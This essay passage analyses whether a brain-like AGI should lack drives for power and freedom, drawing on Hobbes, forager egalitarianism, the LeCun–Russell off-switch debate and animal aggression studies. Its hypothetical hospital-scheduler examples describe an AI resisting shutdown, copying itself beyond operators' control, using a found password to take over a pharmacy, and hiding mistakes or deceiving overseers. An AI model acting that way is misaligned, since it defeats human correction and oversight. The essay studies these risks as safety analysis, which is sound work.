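An agent with only the drive for freedom has no reason to bid once the danger is no greater than the cost of bidding, even if it is certain to succeed. Making the world safer raises the threshold of an agent with both drives, but only to 0.70, because it would like to rule even if nobody threatened it. Safety does not change the threshold of an agent with only the drive for power.

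### What the model leaves out

In the model, the danger from others is fixed, but in a security dilemma it depends on what each side does. Suppose that Owen and Pilar, two of the farmers on the irrigation channel, have only the drive for freedom, and that each would have a 70% chance of subduing the other. When both put the danger, *p*, at 0.2, neither tries, because 0.7 is below the threshold of 0.85. Then Pilar buys a fierce dog for protection, and Owen's estimate of the danger rises to 0.4. His threshold falls to 0.65, so he is now better off striking. If Pilar realises this, she will put the danger to herself at 0.7. Her threshold then falls to 0.35, and she will want to strike before he does, even though neither of them wants to rule.

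On the other hand, the model makes conquest look easier than it is, because the agent needs only one successful bid to become safe. Hobbes's farmer has to keep fighting until nobody is left who could endanger him. If he has a 90% chance of winning each fight and needs to win two, his overall chance is 81%, which is below 85%. Someone who wanted only freedom would be wrong to start, even ignoring the harm the second fight would do him.

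The model also assumes that a ruler is completely free, although Leach and colleagues found that being in charge of others brings little independence. If ruling left the agent with 90% of the value of its freedom, the threshold for an agent with only the drive for freedom would rise from 0.85 to 0.94.

The stronger form of the drive for freedom changes the result in the other direction, because an agent that minds others having power over it, even when they don't use it, is unhappy while it waits. If this unhappiness lowers the value of waiting by 0.3, the threshold falls from 0.85 to 0.55, slightly lower than for an agent with the weaker form and a drive for power. How strongly an agent dislikes unused power over it could therefore matter as much as whether it has a drive for power.

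The model also leaves out conscience. If guilt about subduing people lowered the agent's payoff by 0.2 whether or not the attempt succeeded, an agent with only the drive for freedom would never bid for power at these values. The model doesn't include other goals either, such as finishing operations. If ruling would serve one of them, that benefit would take the place of *d* in the calculation, even for an agent with neither drive.

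### How foragers restrain would-be rulers

The model's agent can only wait or fight alone, but Hobbes writes in *Of the Difference of Manners* that people who fear oppression will either strike first or "seek aid by society". The anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who studied human societies and wild chimpanzees, thinks our ancestors relied on the second method for thousands of generations.

Boehm (1993), in *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, argues that foragers deliberately keep each other equal. Anthropologists had usually explained this equality by circumstances, such as a nomadic life with little stored food, which leaves little wealth for anyone to accumulate. Boehm drew on 48 societies around the world, from small hunting bands to settled chiefdoms. In his account, followers dominate their leaders and share a moral code against bossiness. They first use gossip,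 criticism and ridicule against a domineering leader, and if those don't work, they disobey. *Protecting the tribe from dominant leaders*, a later discussion of such "leveling mechanisms", also lists deserting, removing and even assassinating the leader.

Boehm thinks these people have a drive for power. In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), he argues that humans, like other apes, have a nature that leads readily to domination, and that the weak must keep uniting against the strong to stay free. Teaching notes from Southern Illinois University Edwardsville summarize his view as "Dominate if possible, but by all means avoid being dominated."

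This maxim fits the agent with both drives, and the model shows how a band of such agents could live as equals. If thirty people will combine against anyone who tries to rule, no member is in much danger from any other, so *p* is low. Any member's own bid for power would probably fail for the same reason, so *s* is low too. Once *s* is under 0.10, even an agent with only a drive for power has no reason to bid. A band can therefore stay equal even if its members want power, as long as each of them prefers joining the coalition to trying to rule.

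If Boehm is right, Hobbes was wrong to think that people without a government must master one another to be safe. But the foragers' freedom still depends on power. Boehm describes their equality as a peculiar kind of hierarchy, with the weak on top. The coalition's power is more limited than a chief's, since its members stop a man from giving orders but don't tell him how to spend his day. However, a man whose neighbours may kill him for being arrogant has some reason to be careful how he behaves, which is Simpson's complaint about coalitions. Boehm also says that this equality often applies more to men than to women, and that there were no dominators "outside the family", so some of the men who guarded their own freedom may have dominated their families.

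The evidence for Boehm's theory is limited. He acknowledges that he based his survey on slim ethnographic evidence, and that Stone Age politics can only be inferred indirectly. Other scholars, including David Erdal and Andrew Whiten, at first resisted his interpretation, though he later considered it widely accepted. The evidence is limited partly because successful control of leaders is hard to see. Boehm thinks that leaders who know their followers are watching will rarely provoke them, so a visitor may see no control at all. A visitor would see the same thing in a band whose members were equal for some other reason.

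Even the visible behaviour can have another explanation. In some forager societies, a successful hunter and everyone around him play down his skill and the quality of the meat. This looks like a rule against boasting, which would support Boehm. In *Social status part 2/2*, Byrnes explains it mainly by a wish to be liked. People gain admiration by doing favours, so a considerate hunter avoids making others feel outdone.

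The history of larger societies is less encouraging. By Boehm's account, humans were basically egalitarian until about 12,000 years ago, but from about 5,000 years ago they increasingly lived in chiefdoms with hereditary leaders, some of which grew into despotic civilisations. In a passage reproduced in P2P Foundation's *Reverse Dominance Hierarchy and State Formation*, he describes the political tension within any such egalitarian order as potentially explosive. Such an order probably works best in small groups, where everyone knows who is acting superior and can count on the others to agree.

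### Leaving, and living under rules

A forager with an overbearing leader can also walk away. Suppose that leaving guarantees the agent's freedom but lowers its payoff by 0.1. Leaving then has a payoff of 0.9, which is better than waiting. An agent with only the drive for freedom would bid only if its chance of success were above 0.95, and if the loss from leaving were less than 0.05, it would never bid. An agent with both drives would still bid at any chance above 0.63, because leaving doesn't give it power over anyone.

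The possibility of leaving can also protect people who stay. A leader whose followers can easily join another band has to treat them well or lose them, so *p* falls for everybody. This may be one reason farming and stored food went along with stronger rulers, since it is harder to walk away from a field than from a campsite. Leaving is the smallholder's most peaceful way out, but for an AI like the hospital scheduler it might mean copying itself to computers outside its operators' control, which would be one of the most alarming things it could do.

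Shared rules lower *p* without anyone having to leave. Hobbes thought that fear of death and the hope of a comfortable life would lead people to accept a common power, especially people who like ease or learning. Under a government, a farmer no longer needs to subdue his neighbours. But the government now has power over him, so if he has the stronger form of the drive for freedom, he faces one large danger in place of many small ones.

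Machiavelli proposes a more modest remedy. Since the protector who becomes a tyrant starts by doing favours, he thinks a republic needs institutions that let citizens earn a reputation by doing good but stop them from using it to harm liberty. The lock on Ruth's sluice gate is a similar safeguard. It makes Ruth less dangerous to Owen without making him more dangerous to her, so neither has a reason to strike first. Pilar's dog had the opposite effect because Owen couldn't tell what it was for.

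### Does a drive for power turn into a drive for freedom?

The sergeant who gladly obeys his officers and bullies his recruits suggests that a drive for freedom needn't turn into a drive for power. Byrnes's model allows this combination because two people's shares of the lead add up to 100% within each relationship, so the sergeant may have 10% with his captain and 90% with a recruit. *Social status part 2/2* suggests why he might prefer the 10%. He may admire the captain, and so tend to want what the captain wants. He may also like having someone else to blame. Byrnes gives the example of a nervous worker helping to carry an expensive machine through a narrow doorway, who is relieved when a colleague takes charge. Similarly, a sergeant who treats recruits cruelly on the captain's orders can enjoy commanding them and leave the guilt to the captain.

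In *Of the Difference of Manners*, Hobbes argues that people secretly hate an equal who does them a favour too large to repay, because obligation feels like servitude. He says they tend to love an acknowledged superior who does the same, since they were already beneath him. For example, a bully who can't bear to owe his brother-in-law money may be proud to owe his career to a general. This observation is about gratitude and isn't evidence about enforcers, but it suggests that people may resent control by an equal and accept it from someone above them.

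The sergeant's obedience may still be less reliable than it looks. In the model, an agent with only a drive for power doesn't mind being controlled, but will try to overthrow anyone if it has more than a 10% chance of success. The sergeant obeys because he has something to lose. Suppose that his command over the recruits, which depends on the captain's support, is worth 0.5 to him, and that taking over the whole company would be worth 0.8. If *s* is his chance of success, he would rebel only if 0.8*s* − 0.05 were more than 0.5, which means *s* above about 0.69. If the captain took the recruits away, the sergeant would have nothing to lose, and the threshold would fall to about 0.06.

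A drive for power can therefore give someone a reason to want independence, but mainly when a superior interferes with their command over others. Leach and colleagues found that people under someone else's control tend to feel that they have little influence too, so anyone who wants influence will often want to be rid of a controlling boss. An AI hospital scheduler with this motive might let the head of surgery change any plan, and resist only when she tried to take away its control of the nurses' rota.

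## Which of the two should a brain-like AGI leave out?

Suppose programmers could remove either drive from a reward function without affecting anything else. Some people would remove only the drive for power and expect that to be enough. Others would also remove the drive for freedom, because it gives an AI a reason to resist correction. Still others would keep some of the drive for freedom, so that the AI could refuse to serve a tyrant.

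### Is it enough to remove the drive for power?

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people fear an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate. Intelligence, like horns, helps an animal reach its goals but doesn't make it want to rule. Our ancestors were violent primates among whom intelligence was the key to rank, so intelligence and the wish to dominate look inseparable to us. If we had descended from elephants, whose females cooperate closely without clear hierarchies, we might link intelligence with cooperation instead. AI never went through natural selection, so LeCun and Zador see no reason why it would have a survival instinct or want to take over the world.

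The psychologist Steven Pinker had already made a similar argument in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015). He blames history's despots on natural selection, which shaped "testosterone-sensitive circuits in a certain species of primate". He thinks that stories of AI takeover wrongly attribute the psychology of alpha males to intelligence in general.

This is a good argument against the idea that any sufficiently clever machine will love power for its own sake. It applies less well to brain-like AGI, because programmers who copied human social instincts would be copying what evolution produced, possibly including the circuits Pinker has in mind. The argument gives these programmers a reason to leave out the drive for power, but it doesn't give them grounds to assume the drive will be absent.

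Even if designers leave out the desire for power over others, competition might bring it back. HumanProgress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* describes the view of Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who thinks that competition between companies and between armed forces amounts to natural selection and will make AI systems selfish and eager to dominate. Byrnes also expects competitive pressure to replace generous AGIs with ruthless ones.

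### Russell's coffee robot

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave a different answer in a Facebook discussion that *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. He described a simple mathematical model in which a robot gets reward only for fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off before it gets the coffee, but the robot has a button that switches off the human. The robot's best plan is to press the button, however unlikely the human is to interfere. Russell stressed that nobody had given this robot a desire for power or a survival instinct.

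Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and there is a 1% chance that the human will switch the robot off. Leaving the human alone is then worth 0.99, and pressing the button is worth 1.

Zador objected that attacking humans is risky because they retaliate. He added that a robot powerful enough to ignore this risk would have endless other ways to stay on, such as putting an impenetrable forcefield around its off-switch. LeCun objected that only very stupid designers would omit safeguards from the robot's objective. The table shows what happens if designers subtract 0.5 for each kind of behaviour they want to prevent.

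| What the robot does | No safeguards | Penalty for harming people | Penalties for harming people and for blocking the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the human and the switch alone | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Switches off the human | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Puts a forcefield around the switch | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

LeCun is right that a few extra terms make this robot safe, but each penalty blocks only a route that the designers thought of. A robot that could talk the human into going home early would still get its full reward. Richard Mallah, another participant, said there are too many such caveats to add one by one, and that commercial pressure pushes people to sell AI before they have got it right.

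The middle column is the most relevant to the two drives. A robot behind a forcefield hurts nobody and gives nobody orders, so, like the smallholder, it is free from control but has no power over other people. Zador offered the forcefield as a harmless alternative to killing. Russell replied that a robot nobody could ever switch off was "one of the things we are trying to avoid".

LeCun also pointed out that the robot has no reason to protect itself after it has delivered the coffee, so its owner can turn it off. This works for one cup of coffee, but the hospital scheduler never finishes its task, because it gets a new list of patients every morning. He also said that designers would keep a way of adding new terms to the objective when they noticed bad behaviour. However, a robot that expects a new term to mean less coffee has the same reason to prevent the change as to prevent a shutdown,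 so this reply works only if the robot already accepts correction.

LeCun also thinks instrumental wants are much weaker than hardwired ones. If instrumental wants were strong, he argued, we would see domination in animals that don't live in groups, such as orangutans. But a solitary orangutan has little to gain from dominating others, while a scheduler depends on surgeons and nurses for everything it wants to achieve.

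AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% probability that people can fix a machine's values, while Russell would not accept even the remaining 0.1% risk to humanity's existence. If so, they disagree partly about how much risk is tolerable, which facts about how machines behave won't settle.

*Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, a later critique, doubts that the discussion changed many minds. Pinker has since answered the argument about goals directly, writing in a passage reproduced in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* that a system which pursued one goal while oblivious to all others would be "artificially stupid", and that no technologically sophisticated society would build it and give it power. But a system can be dangerous without being oblivious. A scheduler could know exactly how much the head of surgery would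 hate being deceived and still deceive her. As Pinker himself says, being smart is not the same as wanting something, so understanding what people care about doesn't make a system care about it too. Readers commenting on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* complained that he was still arguing against an "alpha-male lust for domination" and had not engaged with instrumental convergence.

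LeCun now wants to add motives as well as leave one out. In 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, a former Google researcher, proposed giving AI "maternal instincts" because he thinks AI will try to get more control (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* reports that LeCun said he had long advocated something similar. He would build systems that can act only towards goals people give them, within fixed guardrails. These would include subservience to humans, empathy, and many simpler rules, such as not swinging an arm around while holding a kitchen knife. LeCun compares the guardrails to the instincts of animals. This answers Russell better than the argument from evolution does, because his coffee robot was dangerous without any drive for power.

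LeCun remains unworried, as Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. According to *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026), he blames recent incidents with rogue AI agents on leaky sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. A leak would explain how the agents got out, but not what they were trying to do once outside.

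### An off-switch that nobody uses

The forcefield example is also the best argument for leaving out the drive for freedom. Russell's robot wants a forcefield only to protect its coffee deliveries. A robot with an innate drive for freedom would want one even if it had no deliveries to make, because every correction, however sensible, means someone else is deciding for it.

Suppose the hospital installs an off-switch for the scheduler in the head of surgery's office. She has never used it and doesn't expect to. A scheduler with the weaker form of the drive, which objects only to actual interference, wouldn't mind the switch. One with the stronger form would want it removed even when it agreed with her about everything. In the threshold model, this constant discomfort made an agent more willing to try to take control.

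The weaker form is less safe than it seems, because the scheduler tolerates the switch only while it expects nobody to use it. The hospital wants a switch for when something goes badly wrong, and then a scheduler with either form has a reason to resist. Even before then, a scheduler with the weaker form would want to give the head of surgery no reason to open the cabinet. It could do this by scheduling well or by hiding its mistakes, much as a slave might learn to stay on his master's good side. Byrnes warns in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that a ruthless AGI that is merely cautious about getting caught will wait until it has a really good plan.

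The stronger form is easier to satisfy in one respect. Pettit objects to unchecked power, so a scheduler that cared about non-domination might accept an off-switch that a committee could use only under published rules and subject to appeal. A scheduler with the weaker form would still mind being switched off under those rules.

Nobody can write rules for every emergency beforehand. LeCun stressed in the 2019 discussion that people can't predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so they must be able to change a machine's objectives when bad effects emerge. If the head of surgery notices one night that the scheduler is behaving strangely in a way that no rule covers, she should be able to switch it off. A scheduler with the stronger form would object to that discretionary power. The hospital could let her act first and explain herself to the committee afterwards, but the scheduler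 would still have been subject to her discretion until then.

Leaving out the drive for freedom may take no effort. Byrnes quotes Yudkowsky asking whether programmers would really write code, line by line, that makes an AI hate them when it notices its low social status. Humans react this way because natural selection shaped them for life in tribes. An AI would do so only if somebody built the reaction in, and Yudkowsky doubts that anybody would deliberately create "sullen teenager AIs". He was arguing against the hope that an AI will become kind if kind people raise it, since kindness in response to good parents would also have to be built in.

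Yudkowsky's point resembles LeCun and Zador's argument about dominance, although he is far more pessimistic about AI than they are. It gives programmers a reason not to worry about inventing resentment by accident, but it has the same limitation as their argument when applied to brain-like AGI. Programmers who copied a human circuit without fully understanding it might copy the resentment along with the parts they wanted. The scheduler could also learn to dislike being overruled.

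Removing both drives would make the scheduler indifferent to control but would not by itself make it willing to accept correction. Russell's robot had neither drive and still had a reason to block its off switch. A guardrail like LeCun's subservience to humans is meant to supply that willingness. According to a commentary published by illuminem, Hinton told CNN that trying to make AI submit is misguided, and he considers a mother controlled by her baby the only working model of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one.

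But babies control their mothers only in a limited sense. A baby can get its mother out of bed at three in the morning, but it can't stop her from having it vaccinated. If AGIs treated us like this, we might be well looked after but unable to correct them when they were wrong about what was good for us. Hinton's proposal therefore depends much more on getting the AGI's concern for people exactly right at the first attempt than it would if we could correct the AGI later.

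### Should an AI be able to refuse?

LeCun and Zador end their article by saying that even in the worst case robots "will remain under our command". This is less reassuring when we consider who would be in command. In the 2019 discussion, Bengio worried that one power-hungry person might unleash a dangerous AI, and that AI could concentrate more power in the hands of one person or organisation. The introduction to Pinker's *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* quotes a similar warning from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who thought that machines endanger society through what people make of them.

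Human rulers depend on the cooperation of people who can withdraw it. Boehm's foragers restrained domineering leaders partly by disobeying them. A general who orders his troops to close down a parliament has to consider that some may refuse or warn the politicians. If AIs did the troops' work and obeyed every order, a would-be dictator would no longer need to persuade anybody. This is a serious argument against building AIs that want only to comply, and it might seem to be a reason to give them some drive for freedom.

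A moral argument based on self-respect also supports this. Byrnes thinks brain-like AGIs would be conscious even if their designers tried to avoid it. If he is right, it may be wrong to create one that cheerfully accepts insults, or lets people delete it to save an hour's electricity, just as it would be wrong to bring up a child to be a contented servant. For Pettit, the kindly master's slave would be no freer if he stopped minding his position. Likewise, designers who removed the scheduler's wish for freedom would stop it from complaining without changing its position.

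However, self-respect doesn't require a drive for freedom. The scheduler could believe that its interests count, tell the hospital that deletion would destroy something valuable, ask the staff to store a copy, and then leave the decision to them. Laws could also protect it, as they protect infants who can't demand their rights. This answer is incomplete because the scheduler would still depend on other people's goodwill. But as long as nobody can reliably tell whether an AGI's values are good, giving it the means to protect itself from its operators would put everyone else at risk.

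A better reply to the argument from misuse is that the drive for freedom makes an AI refuse for the wrong reason. A scheduler with this drive objects to an order because it comes from someone else. It would resent a sensible instruction from the head of surgery about as much as one from a blackmailer, and the blackmailer could win its help by promising that nobody would ever overrule it again. An AI that cared about the patients would object to what the blackmailer wanted done.

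Byrnes makes a similar point about spite. He isn't worried about an AGI without it, because sympathy for the victims of bullies, together with ordinary planning, is enough to motivate a fight, though some people might think an AGI needs spite for that.

An AI that refuses out of honesty can behave differently from one that refuses out of sympathy. Suppose a hospital director tells an AI scheduler to enter a false diagnosis. If the scheduler takes pride in keeping honest records, it can refuse to enter the diagnosis and do nothing more. If it cares mainly about the patient who will lose her operation, refusing may not save her place, and it may be tempted to lock the director out of the system. Byrnes thinks that sympathy alone would lead a superintelligence to some ruthless plan for maximising pleasure, such as strapping everybody to tables on heroin drips. His proposals counteract this with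 pride in one's own character and respect for other people's preferences. Honesty is therefore the safer of the two motives for resisting misuse, though an AI with honesty alone would help with any crime that didn't involve lying.

This reply doesn't cover a thief who changes the AI instead of giving it orders. Someone who stole the programmers' passwords could rewrite the scheduler's reward function, and a scheduler that accepted correction might let him. A drive for freedom would give the scheduler a reason to resist him, but also to resist the real programmers. A corrigible scheduler should in principle refuse the thief, because he isn't one of the people responsible for it. In practice it might not be able to tell him from the programmers, and a lawfully appointed director who later became corrupt would be even harder to recognise.

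The hospital could reduce the danger without relying on the scheduler's motives. It could require three people in different departments to approve any change to the reward function, so that no thief or director could make one alone. This wouldn't help if all three conspired, but like the lock on Ruth's sluice gate, it would limit what each person could do without giving the scheduler any power over them.

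### Byrnes's disagreeable nerd

Byrnes's favourite plan avoids both compliance and independence. He says he hates it and expects it to fail, and prefers it only because the others look worse. It assumes that one group has built a powerful brain-like AGI and that others will probably do so within a year or two, perhaps within months. One of those later AGIs could be a ruthless superintelligence. Byrnes would have the first group build what he calls a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI", which could read every book and website but not alter them. It would work out how to deal with the danger and explain the options to people.

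Byrnes bases his idea for producing such a motive on how people come to take pride in things. A man who innately loves wine will probably find other wine enthusiasts exciting, come to admire them, and then feel proud of being a connoisseur himself. Similarly, programmers might give an AGI an innate dislike of confusion, a delight in understanding, and a human-like wish for the approval of those it admires. Byrnes hopes it would then take pride in being honest and clear with people, even when they would prefer to hear something else. He admits he is still unsure about parts of the mechanism.

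Byrnes considers corrigibility, in the sense of wanting to be a helpful assistant, "strictly worse and harder". An AGI motivated by immediate human approval will flatter people, and one motivated by eventual approval has a reason to brainwash them. Programmers could instead try to make the AGI proud of being helpful. But most people don't think it's helpful or kind to keep arguing with someone who wants to drop the subject, so an AGI with the usual idea of helpfulness would still tend to flatter. If it told its operators what they wanted to hear about its plan for preventing a catastrophe, they might not discover a mistake until it was too late.

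This objection is about what the AGI tells people, so it doesn't count against having an off-switch. A disagreeable scheduler could tell the head of surgery for the fourth time that her plan for Thursday will leave a theatre empty, and then carry out her plan. It would be stubborn about the facts without minding that she had the final say. The designers therefore don't need to give an AI a drive for freedom to get it to disagree with them.

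Designers have to worry about how much the AGI cares about the future. Byrnes warns that if it cares too much, it will try to escape control and act on its own, and if it cares too little, it won't concentrate on what is important. He tentatively thinks a workable middle level exists, because some humans seem to have found it. The problem with caring too much is the same as with Russell's coffee robot, though the goal is nobler. An AGI could have no drive for freedom or power, want to save humanity, and still break out of its computer because its operators were too slow to listen. Byrnes expects that an AGI which set out to solve the problem alone would almost certainly end up as a global dictator, though he hopes it would be a benevolent one that eventually gave up power.

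Even if the AGI stayed where it was, it might be able to convince its operators of almost anything, and so have a great deal of power over them whether or not it wanted any. Byrnes replies that designers who made mistakes with a corrigible AGI would be in just as much trouble. He may be right that mistakes would be dangerous, but operators who can still switch off a persuasive AGI have at least some chance to notice that they have been talked into something.

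### Four schedulers in four situations

The table compares four hospital schedulers that differ only in these two drives. Each does its job out of habit and has no conscience. They face the following situations.

- **Shutdown:** the hospital announces that it will switch the scheduler off for good on Friday.
- **Wrongful order:** the hospital's director tells it to move a donor's knee operation ahead of a stranger's cancer operation and to record a false medical reason.
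- **Chance to expand:** the pharmacy's software breaks down, and the scheduler finds a password that would let it run the pharmacy.
- **Rival AI:** a private clinic's AI starts to book the hospital's theatres without permission.

| Drives | Shutdown | Wrongful order | Chance to expand | Rival AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Accepts it | Obeys | Leaves the pharmacy alone | Lets the rival have the theatres |
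| Freedom only | Tries to escape or to block it | Resents the order as it would any other | Leaves the pharmacy alone, unless the pharmacy can obstruct it | Keeps the rival out of its own schedule, or offers to divide the theatres |
| Power only | Resists, because it would lose its say over the surgeons | Obeys, as long as it keeps its command over them | Takes over the pharmacy | Tries to bring the rival under its command |
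| Both | Resists | Refuses, or obeys in return for more power | Takes over the pharmacy | Tries to subdue the rival |

A drive for power makes the scheduler worse in nearly every column. A scheduler with only this drive may be especially dangerous when it faces a shutdown, because it has nothing left to lose, like the sergeant whose captain has taken away his recruits. None of the arguments for keeping some drive for freedom applies to a drive for power, and people who disagree on the other questions here would presumably still leave it out.

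In the second column, no scheduler refuses the order because it is wrong. The one with neither drive obeys. The one with only the drive for freedom might refuse, but it might equally refuse an order to put the cancer patient first. Adding honesty and sympathy to the scheduler with neither drive would help much more than adding a drive for freedom. With honesty and sympathy, it would decline to record the false reason and tell the head of surgery what the director had asked for. If someone responded by switching it off, it would accept that, unless its sympathy for the cancer patient was strong enough to make it fight.

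The same caution applies to the pharmacy scheduler. With neither drive and no strong goals, it would leave the password alone. But if it badly wanted operations to go ahead and late anaesthetic deliveries were delaying them, it would have a reason to use the password. A rule against using any system without permission, like one of LeCun's guardrails, would help unless the scheduler could find another way to the same result, such as frightening the pharmacist into handing over control.

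The rival AI is the hardest case for people who would leave out both drives. A scheduler that doesn't mind losing the theatres won't defend them. Like Hobbes's farmers who only wanted to live within modest bounds, AIs that don't want power may lose ground to those that do. In 2019 LeCun proposed building other AIs for defence. He argued that a specialised machine designed to neutralise a rogue one would always win if both had similar computing resources, and he compared these machines to police whose jurisdiction covered only AI systems. Bengio understood Russell to be worried that the police AIs could have misaligned values too, and would be armed.

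An AI could also become dangerous by trying to protect itself from rivals. A commenter on Byrnes's *Notes* suggested making AIs risk-averse, so that they would prefer a small, certain payment to a gamble on taking over the world. Byrnes replied that a risk-averse AI would see rogue AIs as a threat to its survival, and that it could stop them more easily by escaping onto the internet than by advising humans, which would make it a rogue AI too. The commenter answered that such an AI would prefer a nearly certain way of halving the danger to a less certain way of ending it. That might be true if cooperating with humans were the safer choice, but Byrnes doubts that people would reliably follow the AI's advice, and if they didn't, the cautious choice could be to escape.

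The hospital could let the scheduler report the clinic's AI to the head of surgery and leave her to cancel the bookings. A scheduler with neither drive could do this if it were honest and attentive, and it would never need authority over the other machine. But this would be slower. If the clinic's AI makes its bookings at two in the morning, the head of surgery may not see the report until patients are already waiting outside the theatres.

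## Can one drive be left out without the other?

Designers can leave out one drive and keep the other only if the two depend on different parts of the reward function. Nobody has found a circuit for either drive in the human brain. The closest evidence comes from aggression in animals, which fight both to get their way and to protect themselves. Biologists have tried to separate these two kinds of fighting by stimulating or silencing brain cells and by selective breeding.

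### Attack and defence in rodents

In the 1970s the psychologists Robert and Caroline Blanchard put unfamiliar male rats into established colonies. *Aggressive behavior in the rat* (Blanchard and Blanchard, 1977) distinguishes offensive from defensive attack. The colony's dominant male attacks offensively, biting the newcomer mostly on the back. The newcomer runs away, freezes, rears up to face him, or lies on his back to protect it. If he can't escape, he may bite too, but he aims at the face. The same rat can behave either way, depending on whose colony he is in.

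Later researchers looked for the cells behind each kind of attack. Many studied the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain that Byrnes counts as part of the Steering Subsystem. Lin, Boyle and colleagues (2011), in *Functional identification of an aggression locus in the mouse hypothalamus*, made some of its neurons sensitive to light. When they switched these neurons on with light, male mice attacked females and inanimate objects as well as other males. When they silenced the same area with a drug, males attacked each other less until the effect wore off.

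Some mice also seek out fights. In *Hypothalamic control of male aggression-seeking behavior* (2016), Falkner, Grosenick and colleagues let male mice earn brief access to a weaker male they could attack. Silencing part of the hypothalamus made the mice seek these encounters less, and stimulating it made them seek the next one sooner and attack harder. The weaker male posed no threat, so this is the closest the rodent research comes to a drive for power.

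The same small area also contributes to self-defence. Wang, Talwar and colleagues (2019) found in *Hypothalamic Control of Conspecific Self-Defense* that silencing certain cells there made mice less able to defend themselves against an aggressor, while stimulating the cells produced defensive behaviour. The cells most active in defence were mainly towards the front of the area. Destroying the whole area would therefore weaken both attack and defence, but a more precise intervention might affect mostly one of them.

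Offensive and defensive attack match the two drives only loosely. The resident rat wants the newcomer gone rather than obedient, so in one respect he resembles the smallholder who wants the landlord off his land. The newcomer reacts to teeth close to his face. Nothing in these experiments suggests that he minds the resident's power over him while the resident is asleep. At most, defensive attack resembles the weaker form of the drive for freedom, which is directed only against actual interference.

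### Tame foxes and calm humans

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness. He and his colleagues tested how each young fox reacted to a person who tried to feed and touch it, and bred only from the tamest. Lyudmila Trut, who took over the project, reports in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999) that the tamest foxes, which she calls the "elite", whimper for attention and lick people as dogs do. Elite foxes made up 18% of pups in the tenth generation, 35% in the twentieth, and 70 to 80% by the time she wrote.

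An ordinary farmed fox may bite a person who grabs it, while an elite fox, bred for tameness, lets people pick it up. Selection may have removed a drive for freedom, but elite foxes also like people, so they may accept being held for the company and still struggle against a trap. The test also measured only how foxes behave towards people, so we can't tell from it whether a tame fox is gentler with a weaker fox. Laboratory rats give some reason to doubt that it is, since they tolerate handling far better than wild rats do, yet dominant males among them still attack newcomers to their colonies.

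Selection for one trait can change others. Trut reports floppy ears and patchy coats among the tame foxes. But Lord, Larson and colleagues (2020) argue in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* that the foxes' ancestors came from Canadian fur farms, where breeders had already produced some of these features.

The primatologist Richard Wrangham thinks humans went through something similar without a breeder. *The Goodness Paradox* (2019) distinguishes reactive aggression, a hot-tempered response to a threat or insult, from proactive aggression, which is planned. Compared with chimpanzees, humans show little reactive aggression and a lot of the planned kind. Wrangham's explanation is that our ancestors got together to execute violent bullies, so men with bad tempers left fewer descendants, while the ability to plan an execution remained useful. The evidence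 for this is indirect and comes from fossils, living foragers and other apes.

Wrangham's distinction cuts across the two drives, since people can use either kind of aggression for either purpose.

| | To escape control | To gain control |
|---|---|---|
| **Reactive** | A prisoner punches the guard who grabs him | A foreman hits a worker who answers back |
| **Planned** | Prisoners spend a year digging a tunnel | A general plots a coup |

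If Wrangham is right, evolution made people calmer but left them able to plan an escape or a coup. Designers who removed only the hot-tempered reactions from an AGI would likewise leave it able to make such plans. A hospital scheduler built this way would never lash out at the head of surgery, but it could still spend months planning how to get rid of her.

Evidence from foxes and humans suggests that inherited social motives can change separately to some extent. But a breeder can select only on behaviour, and gets whatever mixture of brain changes produces it. A programmer could choose individual parts of an AGI's reward function, but would need a theory of what those parts are.

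### Byrnes's friend-or-enemy circuit

Byrnes proposes such a theory in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), a preprint he first posted in 2024. The theory tries to explain how learned thoughts can trigger innate reactions when innate circuits have no access to learned concepts. For example, the thought "Zoe is annoyed with me" has to set off an innate reaction, but the genome can't contain a description of Zoe.

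Byrnes's solution uses your own feelings as a guide to other people's. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* gives a simple example. Over the years, part of your brain learns to predict when you are about to cringe, for instance because somebody is going to punch you in the stomach. Seeing a stranger punched in the stomach activates some of the same concepts, so the predictor produces a weaker version of the same signal. Byrnes calls this a transient empathetic simulation. It is involuntary, lasts a fraction of a second, and needn't lead to kindness, since someone who gloats at a rival's pain uses it too.

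The proposed circuit has four steps.

1. Innate detectors respond to signs of a person, such as a face or a voice, and switch on a signal that means "I am thinking about a person".
2. While this signal is on, the circuit treats the predictors' output as the other person's pleasure or displeasure.
3. A setting that runs from "friend" to "enemy" determines whether that feeling is good or bad for you. A friend's pleasure is rewarding and an enemy's pleasure is unpleasant.
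4. Your level of arousal, which reflects how much seems to be at stake with this person, makes the reaction stronger or weaker.

A simplified formula for the reward is *s* × *a* × *p*, where *s* is the setting (positive for a friend and negative for an enemy), *a* is arousal, and *p* is how pleased the other person seems. Suppose Zoe is upset, with *p* = −0.5, and arousal is 1. If *s* is 0.8, the reward is −0.4, and you feel bad for her. If *s* is −0.8, the reward is +0.4, and you enjoy it.

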